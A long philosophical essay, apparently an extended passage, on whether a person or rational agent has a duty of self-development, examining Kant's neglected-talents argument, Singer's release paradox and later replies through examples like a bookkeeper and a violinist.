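# Whether a Rational Agent Has a Duty to Keep Developing Its Knowledge and Virtues

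## The question, and the kinds of failing that stopping might be

Self-development is the improvement of one's own knowledge, character or abilities, and many philosophers have thought it a duty. Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green all explained the good human life in terms of developing human nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797) that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Other philosophers think there is no duty of self-development, or that there is one only when other people depend on what a person can do.

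A woman of forty keeps the accounts of a small firm well. She is honest, and her friends can rely on her. One evening she decides that this is enough, and that she will learn nothing more and change in no respect. She is neither ill nor in despair, and she does not intend to get worse. What, if anything, is wrong with her decision?

People who object when an agent stops developing her knowledge and virtues may mean any of five things: that she is imprudent, that her life is going less well than it would have gone, that she is wronging someone, that she is irrational, or that her values are getting worse, which is corruption. In most real lives these problems occur together, so it is easy to argue for one and think you have shown another. But each can occur without the other four.

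### Five charges

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines prudence, in the narrow sense, as skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. Whether stopping at forty is imprudent in this sense depends partly on how skills change with age. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses a German survey that tested a representative sample of adults in literacy and numeracy and retested them three and a half years later. On average, literacy rose until 46 and numeracy until 41, after which literacy fell slightly and numeracy more steeply. Among employed people who used these skills less than the median worker did, decline began in the mid-thirties, while those who used them more showed no average decline up to 65, where the data end.

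So the German figures give her little cause for alarm if she stops learning but still reads contracts and checks budgets every day, and some cause if she also stops using what she knows. Even this is an inference from a correlation, because nobody assigned the workers to heavy or light use, and people who read a great deal may differ in other ways that protect them.

Imprudence can also occur without the other failings. Suppose the woman knows that her firm plans to change its software, that she will lose her job if she cannot work the new system, and that she will then be poor at sixty, but she does not care what happens to her at that age. Her refusal to learn is imprudent whatever happens next. Now suppose the firm drops the plan and she works on contentedly until she retires. Her life has gone no worse, nobody has a grievance, her values haven't changed, and her decision never clashed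 with anything she wanted. Kant would dispute that there was no clash, since he held that every human being necessarily wants happiness. But he also held that nobody can form a definite idea of what would make them happy, and that prudence therefore yields only advice, not commands.

Conversely, bad luck can make a life poorer without any imprudence. Suppose a good doctor, on good evidence, mistakenly warns the woman that her heart is too weak for the evening classes she had looked forward to. She sensibly skips them and misses something she would have loved. Most theories of well-being can agree that her life is poorer for it, but they disagree about a woman who would never have enjoyed the classes and does not miss them. Perfectionism is the view that a good life develops certain capacities, or achieves certain goods, to a high degree, whether or not one wants them. On that view, her life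 may still be poorer without the classes.

It is less clear how much poorer her life would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an excellent life need not be the one with the most well-being, because excellence may require sacrifice. A perfectionist could therefore judge her life less excellent without thinking it was worse for her. Perfectionists also need not demand the maximum. Those who define perfection as the development of human nature have trouble accepting less, since a person capable of much more has hardly perfected her nature by being competent. Those who start from a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, can more easily allow that some amount is enough, and a competent, decent woman of forty may already have it.

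She wrongs someone if she withholds what she owes that person. Suppose she promised her diabetic sister that she would learn to give the injections, and now she refuses to. Her sister has a complaint even if a nurse takes over the next morning and breaking the promise neither makes the woman herself worse off nor was likely to. She need not have become a worse person either. Decent people do break promises, and she may care about her sister and about promises as much as before. And if she no longer aims to help with the injections, her refusal doesn't defeat any purpose she still has.

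Irrationality here means a conflict among the things a person intends, wants and believes. One simple case is violating Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills, insofar as she is rational, the necessary means within her power. The woman is set on reading for herself the letters her grandmother left in Polish and knows that she must learn Polish to do so, yet she remains resolved to learn nothing. She is irrational until she gives up either the aim or the resolution. But she may be better off not reading the letters. If she has reason to expect an ugly family secret in them, a prudent friend would advise her to leave them unread. Kant warned that greater insight might only give a person a sharper view of evils she cannot avoid.

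A person can become corrupt without deciding to. The woman has resolved not to change, but she spends the next ten years among colleagues who pad their expenses, and each year she cares a little less whether the accounts are true. By her own standard of honesty at forty, she has become worse. Perhaps nobody ever asks her to sign a false return, so she cheats no one and, unless virtue is itself part of well-being, loses nothing. She could not have foreseen the change, and her new values are consistent with each other. Kant suspected that many people who lived long, blameless lives had merely been lucky to escape temptation. He also thought that virtue offers no security against new temptations if it is only a habit and does not come from firm principles that the person keeps purifying. If he was right, nobody can preserve a good character by leaving it alone. But this claim is as much about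 psychology as about duty, and he gives no evidence of how fast an untended character decays.

### What she might stop developing

Her resolution covers three things: what she knows, what she cares about and how steadily she acts on it, and what she is able to do. Kant grouped knowledge and abilities under the cultivation of our natural powers, and treated cultivating the will as a separate task. Arguments about development often concern only one of the three and don't apply well to the other two.

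The standard argument for developing abilities is that they are useful for all sorts of purposes, but those include bad ones. Kant observed that intelligence, courage and persistence can become extremely harmful in someone whose will is not good, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. The argument depends on the person's values already being good, and it gives her no reason to improve them.

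Arguments for knowledge tend to have a similar limit. If the woman finds out which pension pays best, she will be better at getting what she already wants. Because this improvement is measured by her present wants, such an argument needs a further premise to show that she should change them.

Conversely, her duty to be kinder gives her no reason to take up the cello. She also has more choice about which talents to develop than about which virtues. Kant allowed people to choose which talents to cultivate according to their circumstances and preferred occupation, so she may drop the cello for carpentry, but it would be strange to let her drop honesty for courage in the same way.

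### Imperfect duties, and duties to oneself

Even philosophers who believe in a duty to develop rarely think that she must study every evening. They usually call it an imperfect duty. McCarty (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duties*, traces the term to the seventeenth-century jurists Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, who distinguished perfect rights, which the law should enforce, from imperfect ones, which people ought to respect without legal compulsion. Kant instead defined a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in favour of inclination. That definition suggests that an imperfect duty does allow such exceptions, and the British philosopher W. D. Ross asked what sort of duty we could be free to do or not as we feel inclined. The answer is that an imperfect duty requires us to adopt an end but leaves open when, how and how far we act on it.

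Scholars still dispute how much choice an imperfect duty leaves, mostly in discussing the duty to help others. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld read Kant strictly: a person may pass up a chance to serve the end only when doing so would conflict with another duty. On Kleingeld's version, a student may put off helping people to study for an exam, because studying also falls under a duty, but she must stop studying to help an injured hiker. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends a looser reading, on which a person may sometimes pass up such a chance simply because she would rather do something else.

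Much of the disagreement concerns one sentence, in which Kant says that an imperfect duty does not permit exceptions to the maxim (the principle on which a person acts). It only lets one maxim of duty limit another, as love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour. Strict readers take such a competing duty to be the only excuse for holding back. Galvin takes it as an example of how someone can hold back on an occasion without abandoning the end. The looser reading seems more natural for self-development, because Kant says of that duty that no principle of reason fixes how far a person must go, and he does not mention competing duties there.

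Neither side helps the woman of forty, because she has given up the end itself rather than just skipped an evening's study. Kant marked the fulfilment of an imperfect duty as +*a* and an ordinary failure, which is a mere lack of virtue, as 0. Failure becomes −*a*, or vice, only when the person makes it her principle not to comply. Someone who lets her piano playing slide out of laziness is at 0, but a resolution never to learn anything again looks very much like a principle of not complying, and therefore like vice.

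If the woman has a duty to keep developing herself, she might owe it to other people, to herself, or to nobody in particular. In the last case, it is just something she has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes a duty owed to oneself from a duty that only concerns oneself. If a man promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats, the duty concerns what he wears, but he owes it to the friend. A lifeguard who swims laps and a surgeon who exercises her hands are developing themselves, but perhaps for the sake of swimmers and patients. When no one else depends on the woman, she can wrong someone by stopping only if she owes it to herself to go on. But a person who is owed something can normally waive it, which raises the question whether she could release herself from the duty.

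### Standing still, drifting and getting worse

Stagnation means that an agent's knowledge, values or abilities stop improving, without necessarily getting worse. A translator whose French is no better or worse at sixty than at forty has stagnated in that ability. Stagnation does happen, at least on average. Among the white-collar workers over forty whom Hanushek and colleagues studied, those who used their skills less than average showed no significant change in them.

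Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that is not a response to reasons the agent has or would accept. Suppose a man who spends his weekends volunteering at the town library moves to a street where many of his neighbors play golf. Five years later, he cares about golf and not about the library. No argument persuaded him, and he cannot name an experience that showed him the library mattered less. If he had stopped caring because he learned that nobody used the library, the change would have been a response to a reason.

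Corruption is a change in values for the worse, as judged by a stated standard. By the standard of equal treatment, a clever speaker corrupts a juror by persuading her that foreigners deserve less of a hearing. She has not drifted, because she changed her mind for reasons she accepts, even though they are bad ones. Drift can also be harmless or even good. A miser with generous friends, for example, may become generous without ever thinking about it. The bookkeeper surrounded by padded expenses both drifted and became corrupt. Her case shows the weakness of resolving to stay the same, since this can at most prevent the changes a person notices.

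### Human nature or rational agency

Some arguments for development rest on what human beings are like. Perhaps people who stop learning grow bored, or lose what they do not use. If so, that may be enough to settle the matter for the woman of forty, who is human, but these arguments do not apply to a rational agent that cannot be bored and does not forget. Kant refused to rest any duty on such facts. He argued that a moral law must hold for every rational being, and that whatever follows only from the particular nature of human beings can at best give them a rule of their own. When he wrote of the "humanity" in a person, he meant the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason, not membership of the species.

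Perfectionists disagree on the same point. Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that Thomas Hurka starts from human beings as living things with certain physical capacities as well as theoretical and practical reason, whereas Green started from the capacity for moral deliberation. Hurka's basis can give the woman a reason to keep her body in training, but a rational being without a body would have no such reason. Brink (2019), in *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, argues that perfectionists should base their demands on agency and leave biology out, because those demands could then bind an agent whatever it happened to want. Brink acknowledges the worry that rational nature is too empty or incomplete a basis for ethical demands, and it is harder to derive "she should learn Polish" from "she is a rational agent" than from a full description of human needs. Still,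 only an argument from rational agency as such can apply to every rational agent.

Kant's man who neglects his talents tests whether reason alone can forbid a comfortable person to do so. The puzzle about release is whether a duty to oneself can bind at all if one can release oneself from it. John Rawls's man who counts blades of grass raises the question of whether a life can go badly even when a person does what he most wants to do. Gregory of Nyssa's Moses, who never stops climbing, and the Stoic sage, who has nothing left to improve, represent opposite views on whether virtue can be completed. An agent who turns down evidence it could have without effort or loss tests whether refusing knowledge can be irrational. Derek Parfit's young Russian, who fears losing his ideals, raises the question of whether a person may protect his values against his own later judgment. Elina Makropulos, alive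 for 342 years, tests whether someone whose character stays fixed can go on having reasons to live. For an agent that can rewrite its own goals, the question is whether its current goals could ever give it reason to replace them. Observations of AI agents over long runs help check how often drift and stagnation occur outside thought experiments.

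## Kant's man who neglects his talents

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a man who finds he has a talent that, with some training, would make him useful for all sorts of purposes. The man is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than take the trouble. He asks whether neglecting his gifts agrees with duty, and Kant answers that it does not. Kant mentions nobody who depends on the man, and his money protects him from most of the usual penalties for learning nothing, so if he does wrong, it must be for some other reason.

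Kant tests the man's decision with the Formula of Universal Law, which permits a person to act only on a maxim that he could also will as a law for everyone. To apply it, the man imagines that choosing his maxim would make all human beings follow it, as if by a law of nature.

Kant begins with the man's maxim, which is roughly that while I am comfortable, I will amuse myself and leave my talents alone, because I prefer it. He then asks whether a world where everyone lived like this could exist. Some maxims fail this test. If everybody who needed money borrowed it on a false promise to repay, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one. But a world of idlers could last indefinitely, since people would still eat, play and have children, and Kant thought the South Sea islanders actually lived that way.

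Kant says the man could not will such a world. As a rational being, he necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, because they are useful to him for all kinds of possible aims. If he willed such a world, he would be willing both that his faculties grow and that, by a law of nature, they rust. Kant holds that a maxim violates a strict duty if nobody could even conceive of it as a universal law, and only a wide, or imperfect, duty if people could conceive of it as one but not will it.

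Kant concludes that the man who neglects his talents fails in a duty to himself, and the premise concerns the man's own faculties, not those of the people who serve him. The argument can also be read as a complaint about freeloading: the idle man needs a doctor who studied and a cook who practised, so he can hardly want everyone to be like him. Kant does say that wrongdoers generally want the rule to hold for other people while they make an exception for themselves. But freeloading wrongs others, so this reading doesn't explain a duty to oneself, and a man who pays his doctor and his cook can answer the charge.

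### What a rational being necessarily wills

The premise cannot be quite right as it stands, because nobody can develop all their faculties. Someone who spends years training as a surgeon cannot spend those same years training as a concert pianist. Kant probably means developing one's powers broadly, which is easier to accept.

The words "necessarily wills" are a bigger problem. If the premise describes what people want, it is false, because the idle man doesn't want to develop anything. Kant can hardly have intended it that way. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he argues that nobody has a duty to pursue their own happiness, because everyone inevitably wants it, and a duty constrains us to adopt an end reluctantly. If everyone inevitably wanted to develop their talents, they could have no duty to do that either. So he must mean that the man would will it if reason governed him completely.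 But this is very close to what the argument was supposed to prove, and it needs its own argument.

Kant gives two reasons for the man to develop his faculties. They are useful to him, and they were given to him for all kinds of possible aims. Kant added the words "and given" in 1786, a year after the first edition, so the original argument rested on usefulness alone. Reason requires the man to will the means to his ends, but he wants good dinners, company and a game of cards, and he already has the means to all three. Training as an engineer would not get him any of them. To show that he needs his talents, Kant has to appeal to aims that the man does not have but might.

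In *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Duindam (2023) builds an argument on those possible aims. A person can achieve an aim only if she remains able to set aims and carry them out, so wanting anything commits her to maintaining that ability. This gives her reason to stay alive and to train herself a little. To justify more than this, Duindam points out that people don't know what they will want later or what circumstances will force them to want. Duindam holds that every agent nevertheless has a standing aim that its particular aims succeed, whatever they turn out to be. Developing one's powers is a necessary means to that aim, so no agent can rationally fail to will it.

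Duindam says "fail to will" to answer an objection from the Kant scholar Allen Wood. Even if Kant has shown that nobody may adopt idleness as a principle, it does not follow that anyone must adopt self-development as an end, because a person may have no policy on the matter. An argument that only rules out principles of idleness would apply to the woman of forty, but not to a man who never gets round to practising the piano.

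Kahn (2024), in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant's Formula*, doubts that all agents have this standing aim. Some self-destructive people seem to want their own plans to fail, and many others have no such general aim. Kahn also objects that Duindam reasons only from ends to means and never uses the Formula of Universal Law. That seems correct, and it creates a difficulty for Kant too. If the man's own will already requires him to train his talents, he can discover that he is going wrong without imagining a world of idlers.

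Reasoning from ends to means also doesn't require the man to develop his talents, because he can give up the end instead, as Duindam accepts. A man of modest wants can often do this; if he one day longs to read Homer in Greek, for example, he can let the longing pass.

He cannot do this with everything. If a revolution takes his money, he will still want to eat, and if his daughter falls ill, he will want to know how to look after her. He therefore has a reason to keep some general abilities in reserve, much as he has a reason to insure his house. But insurance costs money, and a sensible person can decide that he has enough insurance. It is hard to derive from such a reason a duty that binds him no matter how secure he is.

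### Developing abilities for other reasons

Robert Johnson raises a different objection to the universal-law argument. In *Self-Improvement* (2011), he defends a duty to develop one's capacities but denies that universalising a maxim can establish it. Baiasu explains the reasoning in a review of the book. Johnson adopts John Rawls's interpretation of the test, on which everyone necessarily wants to be happy and so cannot rationally will a world that lacks the necessary means to happiness. In a world where nobody aims at their own perfection, people would still learn things. A woman might learn to bake so that she can sell bread, and a boy might learn the guitar to impress a girl. I may need the baker's skill in order to be happy, but I do not need her to have learned it for the sake of improving herself.

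A rational person could therefore will that world. But Kant's duty is to adopt one's own perfection as an end, and nobody in that world has done so. Johnson thinks this omission is what we object to in people who let themselves go. They may have plenty of developed abilities, but "the moral failure is in not taking themselves seriously enough."

Baiasu finds this puzzling, partly because Johnson elsewhere lists five ways in which people can fail themselves and does not include this one. Johnson makes the same objection to Kant's argument for helping others, saying that I will end up helping people anyway as I pursue my own selfish plans, because our plans interlock. Baiasu's more important reply is that nobody can know this. Kant thought that none of us can say what would make us happy, and people who cannot say this cannot know that their wants will fit together. They can count on help only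 if others make a principle of giving it. A rule of helping only if one happens to would not guide anyone's action.

The same reply would apply to talents. If I cannot foresee which abilities I will need, I cannot assume that people will pick up the right ones while pursuing something else, so I should want them to cultivate their abilities on principle. This weakens Johnson's objection, but I do not think it fully answers it. Pursuing happiness is riskier in a world where people learn only what their other plans require, so a cautious person would prefer a different one. But to show that nobody can will such a world without contradiction, Baiasu would need to show that happiness requires cultivation on principle, and the baker's customers seem to manage without it.

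### Humanity and the purposes of nature

Kant's other argument in the *Groundwork* rests on the principle that one must treat humanity, in oneself as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity Kant means rational agency. The argument does not depend on what the idle man wants. Kant says that a man who kills himself to escape a burdensome life uses himself merely as a means to a tolerable condition. The idle man does not use himself this way, and he leaves his humanity intact. But Kant says that conduct must also be in harmony with humanity as an end. Humanity contains predispositions to greater perfection, which belong to nature's ends for us. Someone who neglects them may preserve humanity in himself, but he does not further it.

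This explains better than the universal-law argument why the man would owe the effort to himself. It also explains why a comfortable income makes no difference. The weak point is the move from preserving something to furthering it. If I inherit a fine old house, I respect it by keeping the roof sound, and nobody thinks I must add a wing. Kant tries to close this gap by appealing to nature, much as someone might argue for adding the wing because the architect's drawings included it.

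Early in the *Groundwork*, Kant assumes that every instrument in a living being serves the purpose for which it is best fitted. He argues that nature cannot have given us reason in order to make us happy, since instinct would have done that more safely. Few people would now accept the assumption as a fact about organisms, because natural selection explains how organs come to suit their functions without anyone intending it. Even if nature did intend a man's musical ear for some purpose, he could still ask why he should fulfill it.

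There is another reason to distrust Kant's appeal to nature's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* (2022) notes how many of his arguments about duties to oneself rely on natural law rather than on universalisable maxims or respect for people's free choices. Kant used such reasoning to condemn sex between consenting adults of the same sex as a violation of the humanity in their own persons. If nature's purposes are a bad reason to condemn such sex, they are also a bad reason to develop one's talents.

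Kant's later argument relies much less on nature's purposes. In 1797 he wrote that the power to set themselves ends distinguishes human beings from animals. Someone who treats this power as an end should also want to be able to carry out the ends he sets, so he has a duty to acquire abilities for all sorts of possible ends. Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, says in a note that Kant in his late ethics derives fifteen duties, including this one, from humanity as an end, and only the duty to help others from anything like universal law.

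The later version also partly closes the gap between preserving and furthering, since the power to set ends is not much like a house. A man who can decide to visit his brother in Lisbon but cannot read a timetable, ask for directions or manage his money has that power only in a limited sense, and learning these things makes it more real. But Kant has not shown that the man must keep adding to this power once he can do most of what he is likely to choose.

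Johnson asks what principles people would accept if they respected both themselves and one another. He thinks that in the right circumstances they would accept a principle of self-improvement, and would allow it to be a duty that each person owes to himself or herself. His approach draws on two versions of Kant's principle, the one about humanity and the one about a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who live under laws that each of them could give to all. He rejects arguments from universal law and arguments that rest on a supposed value of humanity.

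Baiasu thinks it odd that these versions should succeed where the universal law formula fails, because Kant called them all formulations of the same law and recommended the universal formula as the stricter method. This is a fair objection to Johnson's interpretation of Kant, but it matters less to Johnson's own position, which only starts from Kant.

Johnson must explain what self-respect requires, which is difficult. One idle man might never have trained his voice because he has always assumed that nothing he did could matter much. Another might know that he sings well, have considered a career in opera, and have decided that he would rather grow roses. The first man seems not to take himself seriously enough. I see no lack of self-respect in the second unless self-respect already includes a commitment to developing one's gifts, in which case the argument assumes its conclusion. Kant saw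 a puzzle even in the idea that a person could bind himself.

### Natural and moral perfection

The argument so far has been about natural perfection, the cultivation of one's powers. Kant ranks the understanding highest among these. His duty of self-perfection also covers moral perfection, which requires one to cultivate one's will until one does one's duty because it is one's duty, without needing any other incentive.

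A man of very limited abilities may be thoroughly good. In *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, Cureton and Hill regard it as a merit of Kant's theory that virtually everyone can make progress towards virtue, whatever their inborn temperament. Talents are distributed less fairly. But moral perfection, for Kant, includes adopting every end that is a duty. If cultivating his talents is such an end, then a man who knows this and refuses falls short morally as well as in his talents.

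Moral perfection leaves latitude too, but here the reason is that people cannot fully know their own motives, not that their circumstances differ. A man who declines to join a fraud may think he acted from honesty when he was only afraid of prison. Since he can never be certain that he acted purely from duty, the moral law can only require him to strive for this. Cureton and Hill describe full virtue as an ideal that human beings must pursue but cannot completely reach.

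Vogt argues in *Duties to Others* that the duty to cultivate talents also significantly limits what we owe to other people, a consequence some people will welcome. A violinist may practise on Saturday morning even though the food bank is short of drivers, because her practice falls under a duty as well. Vogt observes that this is a rather indirect way of leaving people room for their own lives. The violinist's love of music counts against the claims of the food bank only because she has a duty to develop her powers.

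Kant thinks I have a duty to perfect myself but no duty to perfect you. He argues that a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, and that requiring me to do what only you can do would be contradictory. This is convincing for moral perfection, since I can give you reasons to be honest but cannot be honest on your behalf. Even here, Kant thinks I must not tempt you into conduct for which your conscience will later torment you.

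The argument is weaker for natural perfection. A teacher cannot learn for her pupil, but she can do a great deal to help him learn, and parents who never let a child learn to read have plainly failed him. Kant could count part of this help as promoting the happiness of others, which he says we must do. For example, an adult who longs to learn French has an end that I can help with. But a child may have no wish to read, and we would still think that his parents should teach him.

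### Perfection for what?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick complained that Kant's notion of perfection is not determinate until someone states the other ends for which we are to perfect ourselves. Kant defines perfection as the cultivation of one's powers and will so that they can satisfy the requirements of duty. I must therefore know what else duty requires before I can know what to cultivate. The only other end Kant says everyone must adopt is other people's happiness. If that is what my talents are for, a rich man might do better to pay for a hospital than to study medicine badly, and his own development would no longer matter.

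Kant can answer part of this. He advises preparing for ends one cannot yet foresee, and some abilities help with almost any end. Sound judgment, a good memory, reasonable health and the ability to read are useful to both a monk and a smuggler. A man who let all of these decay would be neglecting his perfection on any account of its purpose.

Beyond this common stock, Sidgwick's objection seems right to me. Someone who can already read, reason and look after himself may wonder whether to study law, learn to sail or do neither. Telling him to make himself fit for every possible end does not help him choose, because each choice prepares him for some ends at the expense of others. It also does not help him judge when he has done enough. He can only consult his own ends or borrow those of his society.

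### The islanders

Kant's illustrations show how easily someone applying the duty can adopt the standards of his own society. *Kant's Four Examples* (Mensch, 2024) traces these illustrations through Kant's published work. German readers in 1785 knew the Pacific from popular accounts of James Cook's voyages, and would have recognised at once the islanders whom Kant accuses in the *Groundwork* of devoting their lives to idleness and enjoyment.

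In the same year Kant reviewed a book by his former student Johann Gottfried Herder, who preferred the simple happiness of individuals to the artificial purposes of large societies. Kant asked whether Tahiti might just as well have held happy sheep and cattle if its happy people had never met more cultured nations. In 1786 he criticised Europeans who dreamed of a carefree life in the South Seas. He went further in a 1788 footnote, where he sided with a defender of slavery against an abolitionist and suggested that Africans and Indians inherit a weaker drive to activity. In 1790 he wrote that it is not easy to say why human beings need to exist if one thinks of the native inhabitants of Australia or Tierra del Fuego.

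Mensch concludes that Kant found his racism and his moral teaching wholly compatible, and doubts the deep contradiction that some scholars see between them. This is persuasive as an account of what Kant believed, but whether his arguments commit anyone else to those beliefs is a separate question.

In the universal-law argument, the islanders serve only to show that a world of idlers could exist, and an invented people would do equally well. The remark about Tahiti is also hard to reconcile with the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that every rational being exists as an end in itself. If that is true, a Tahitian who spends his days fishing and talking to his friends need not justify his existence by his achievements, and no number of contented sheep could replace him.

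Still, we cannot simply discard the examples. Pacific islanders had settled land across thousands of miles of open ocean and had learned to steer by the stars and the swell. Kant assumed that people whose abilities differed from his own had developed none. We would expect this mistake if Sidgwick is right, because a duty to develop "one's talents" makes it easy for whoever judges the case to count only the talents he already admires. The poor face similar judgments, and Johnson is careful to deny that his argument blames them for failing to improve themselves when poverty is the cause.

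Without the premise that nature gives us talents for a purpose, Kant cannot argue directly from having a talent to having a duty to use it. He can still use his 1797 argument, which applies to any agent that sets itself ends, human or not. That argument is strong against a man who neglects his mind until he can do nothing but be amused, but much weaker against an engineer who comes into money at fifty and takes up fishing.

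The woman of forty has abilities in good order, and Kant doesn't specify an amount that would show she has too few. If she is making a mistake, it is deciding never to learn anything more. She does not know what she will want at sixty, or what other people will need from her by then, yet she has chosen not to prepare for it.

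## Whether a person can release herself from the duty

A twenty-four-year-old violinist has won several prizes, and her teachers think she could become far better, but she is tired of practising. When a friend tells her that she owes it to herself to go on, she replies that if she owes it to herself, she hereby lets herself off. If she owed the friend five dollars for a coffee, the friend could cancel the debt by saying "my treat". It is hard to say why she can't do the same with a debt she owes to herself.

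Marcus Singer turned this thought into an argument in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). He used three premises:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against her.
2. Anyone who has a right against a person can give it up, and so release that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

If the violinist has a duty to herself to practise, then she has a right against herself that she practise, and she can release herself from the duty by giving up that right. But nobody can release herself from a duty, so she never had this one. If the argument works, it also shows that nobody owes it to herself to look after her health or keep her dignity.

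Singer took the friend's "you owe it to yourself" as an emphatic way of saying that no moral consideration stands against a course of action and that it would be foolish not to take it. This reading fits a tired nurse whose colleagues tell her she owes herself a holiday. But it reduces the violinist's duty to prudence, so she has no duty if she would be just as happy running a café. Anita Allen, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks why we should suppose that people who talk this way do not mean exactly what they say. Perhaps they do, but the same people never claim to have rights against themselves, so ordinary speech does not settle much.

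### Hobbes's sovereign and Kant's two selves

Hobbes and Kant had both seen the difficulty, though Singer cited neither. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that the civil law does not bind a sovereign, because he can repeal any law that troubles him: "he is free, that can be free when he will." Kant stated the problem for morality in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (6:417). If the self that imposes a duty is also the self bound by it, it could always release itself, and so the duty would not bind at all.

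Kant thought he could avoid this problem by distinguishing a person's reason, which gives the law, from her will, which chooses whether to obey it. On this view, the tired violinist has no more authority to cancel her duty than a defendant has to dismiss the case against him. Kant also argued that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because other people's claims bind me only through a law that my own reason gives me. In *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended*, Timmermann (2006) takes this to mean that every moral duty is partly a duty to one's own reason. If so, the argument cannot show that the violinist should practise, since it applies equally to paying her rent. She would first have to know whether reason requires her to develop her talent, and Kant's case of the idle man left that in doubt.

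Timmermann thinks Singer can be answered without dividing a person into two selves. Anyone who says that a person could always release herself from a duty to herself has already assumed that all such duties allow release. Even between two people, release does not always seem possible. I can release you from repaying a loan, but it is far from obvious that I can release you from the duty not to enslave me. Timmermann admits that this only removes an objection and does not show that anyone has a duty to herself.

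### Duties without a power of release

Most of Singer's critics agree with him that nobody can release herself from a duty, but deny that every duty comes with a power of release. Wick (1960) was the first to give this reply, in *More About Duties to Oneself*. It draws on Kant's distinction between juridical duties, which require an outward act that others may enforce, and non-juridical duties, which also require the right motive. A lender can cancel a debt, but my neighbours cannot cancel my duty to care about them, because they cannot stop mattering. Similarly, the violinist might have a duty to give her own abilities proper regard, and she could not cancel it by saying so.

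Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), objects that real duties are ones people can demand and enforce, and that anything else is closer to moral advice. That seems too strict, since no particular hungry person can force me to give to famine relief, yet few people conclude that helping is optional. The bigger problem is that the reply establishes little, because the violinist can respect her powers, think hard about them, and still prefer the café.

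Muñoz himself suggests that some duties may be too important to waive, at least for trivial reasons. If you torture me for fun, you wrong me even if I agreed to it, so perhaps I would also wrong myself by doing myself gross and pointless harm. A woman might wrong herself in this way by wrecking her mind with drugs for a bet, but not by selling her violin, so this version of the duty protects only a minimum of ability.

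Johnson designed his answer for imperfect duties. As Baiasu explains it, Johnson starts from the duty to help others. People in need have a right as a group to some of my help, but none of them has a right to any particular act, so none can waive the duty. Likewise, the violinist has no right against herself to an hour of scales on Tuesday. She owes it to herself to develop some capacity, at some time, to some extent. If she waived all of that, she would give up the end of developing herself, and she cannot waive an end that morality requires her to have.

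The comparison with people in need is weaker than it looks. No single person in need can waive the duty, because the others still have their claims, but the violinist is the only member of her group. Whether she can release herself therefore depends entirely on whether the end is morally required. If Kant or Johnson can show that it is, her announcement does not release her, though she may still give up the violin for carpentry. But if the end is required whatever she says, it is less clear why she owes it to herself to adopt it, rather than simply having to adopt it.

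Johnson also suggests that a person may need more competence to waive a duty than to be under one. This would explain why a twelve-year-old boy can't release himself from learning to read, but it doesn't apply to a clear-headed adult who knows what a career in music involves.

### Claims from later in life

Paul Schofield, in *Duty to Self* (2021), agrees with Singer that a duty one could waive at will would not bind. But he argues that people often cannot waive duties to themselves, because the waiver would have to come from a later point in their lives. A young man who enjoys smoking may have damaged lungs in twenty years, and from that later point of view he could fairly demand that he stop now. Only someone who occupies the later point of view could waive the demand, and the young man does not yet. Schofield treats him as one person whose interests differ at different times, and applies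 the same idea to Parfit's young Russian, who limits what he can do later.

If the violinist will wish at fifty that she had kept playing, she now faces a claim that she can't cancel. The claim is stronger if she can't recover the skill later, because she would have little to complain about if she could take up the violin again at fifty and have lost nothing.

Muñoz objects that Schofield's view forbids too much. Someone who has her wisdom teeth out will be groggy and sore tomorrow, and she cannot get her later self's consent beforehand, yet she does nothing wrong. The violinist can use this objection too, because six hours of daily practice would also burden her later self. Schofield replies that he has not said how demanding these duties are. But he models them on duties to other people, and we may not usually impose a painful operation on one person to spare several others a greater total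 of pain. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, says that Schofield therefore has to explain why duties to one's later self are so much weaker than duties to others.

Another of Schaab's objections, which builds on work by Yuliya Kanygina, is more damaging to a duty of self-development. What a person will want later depends partly on what she does now. If the violinist keeps practising, she may become a musician who is glad that she did. If she stops, she may become a contented café owner who never thinks about music and so has no complaint. Damaged lungs will bother the smoker whatever he comes to care about, but the violinist may lose her ambition along with her skill. Schofield's duty is therefore most plausible for abilities a person will want in any case, such as reading or managing money. It is less plausible for music, and perhaps for virtue too, since a woman who has grown callous may not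 regret it.

Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, has the opposite worry, that ethical and intellectual development are desirable from every point of view, so it is hard to say which one the claim comes from. If Baehni is right, the appeal to different times doesn't explain why we should develop. But if some points of view include no interest in development, as the callous woman's seems not to, then the people who most need the duty may not be bound by it.

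Schofield also needs to explain how people who will die soon can have duties to themselves, since no later self can make claims on them. He argues that a person in one role can make demands on herself in another role at the same moment, as when someone who plays chess and teaches philosophy owes it to herself, as a chess player, to go to the club. Baehni replies with an artist who cares only about her art and a monk content with his devotions, neither of whom seems to have a second role from which to object. Schaab adds that Schofield allows such duties only where a person cannot leave the role just by deciding to. The violinist could hardly stop being a musician in one evening, but she probably could over a few years.

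### Bound until released

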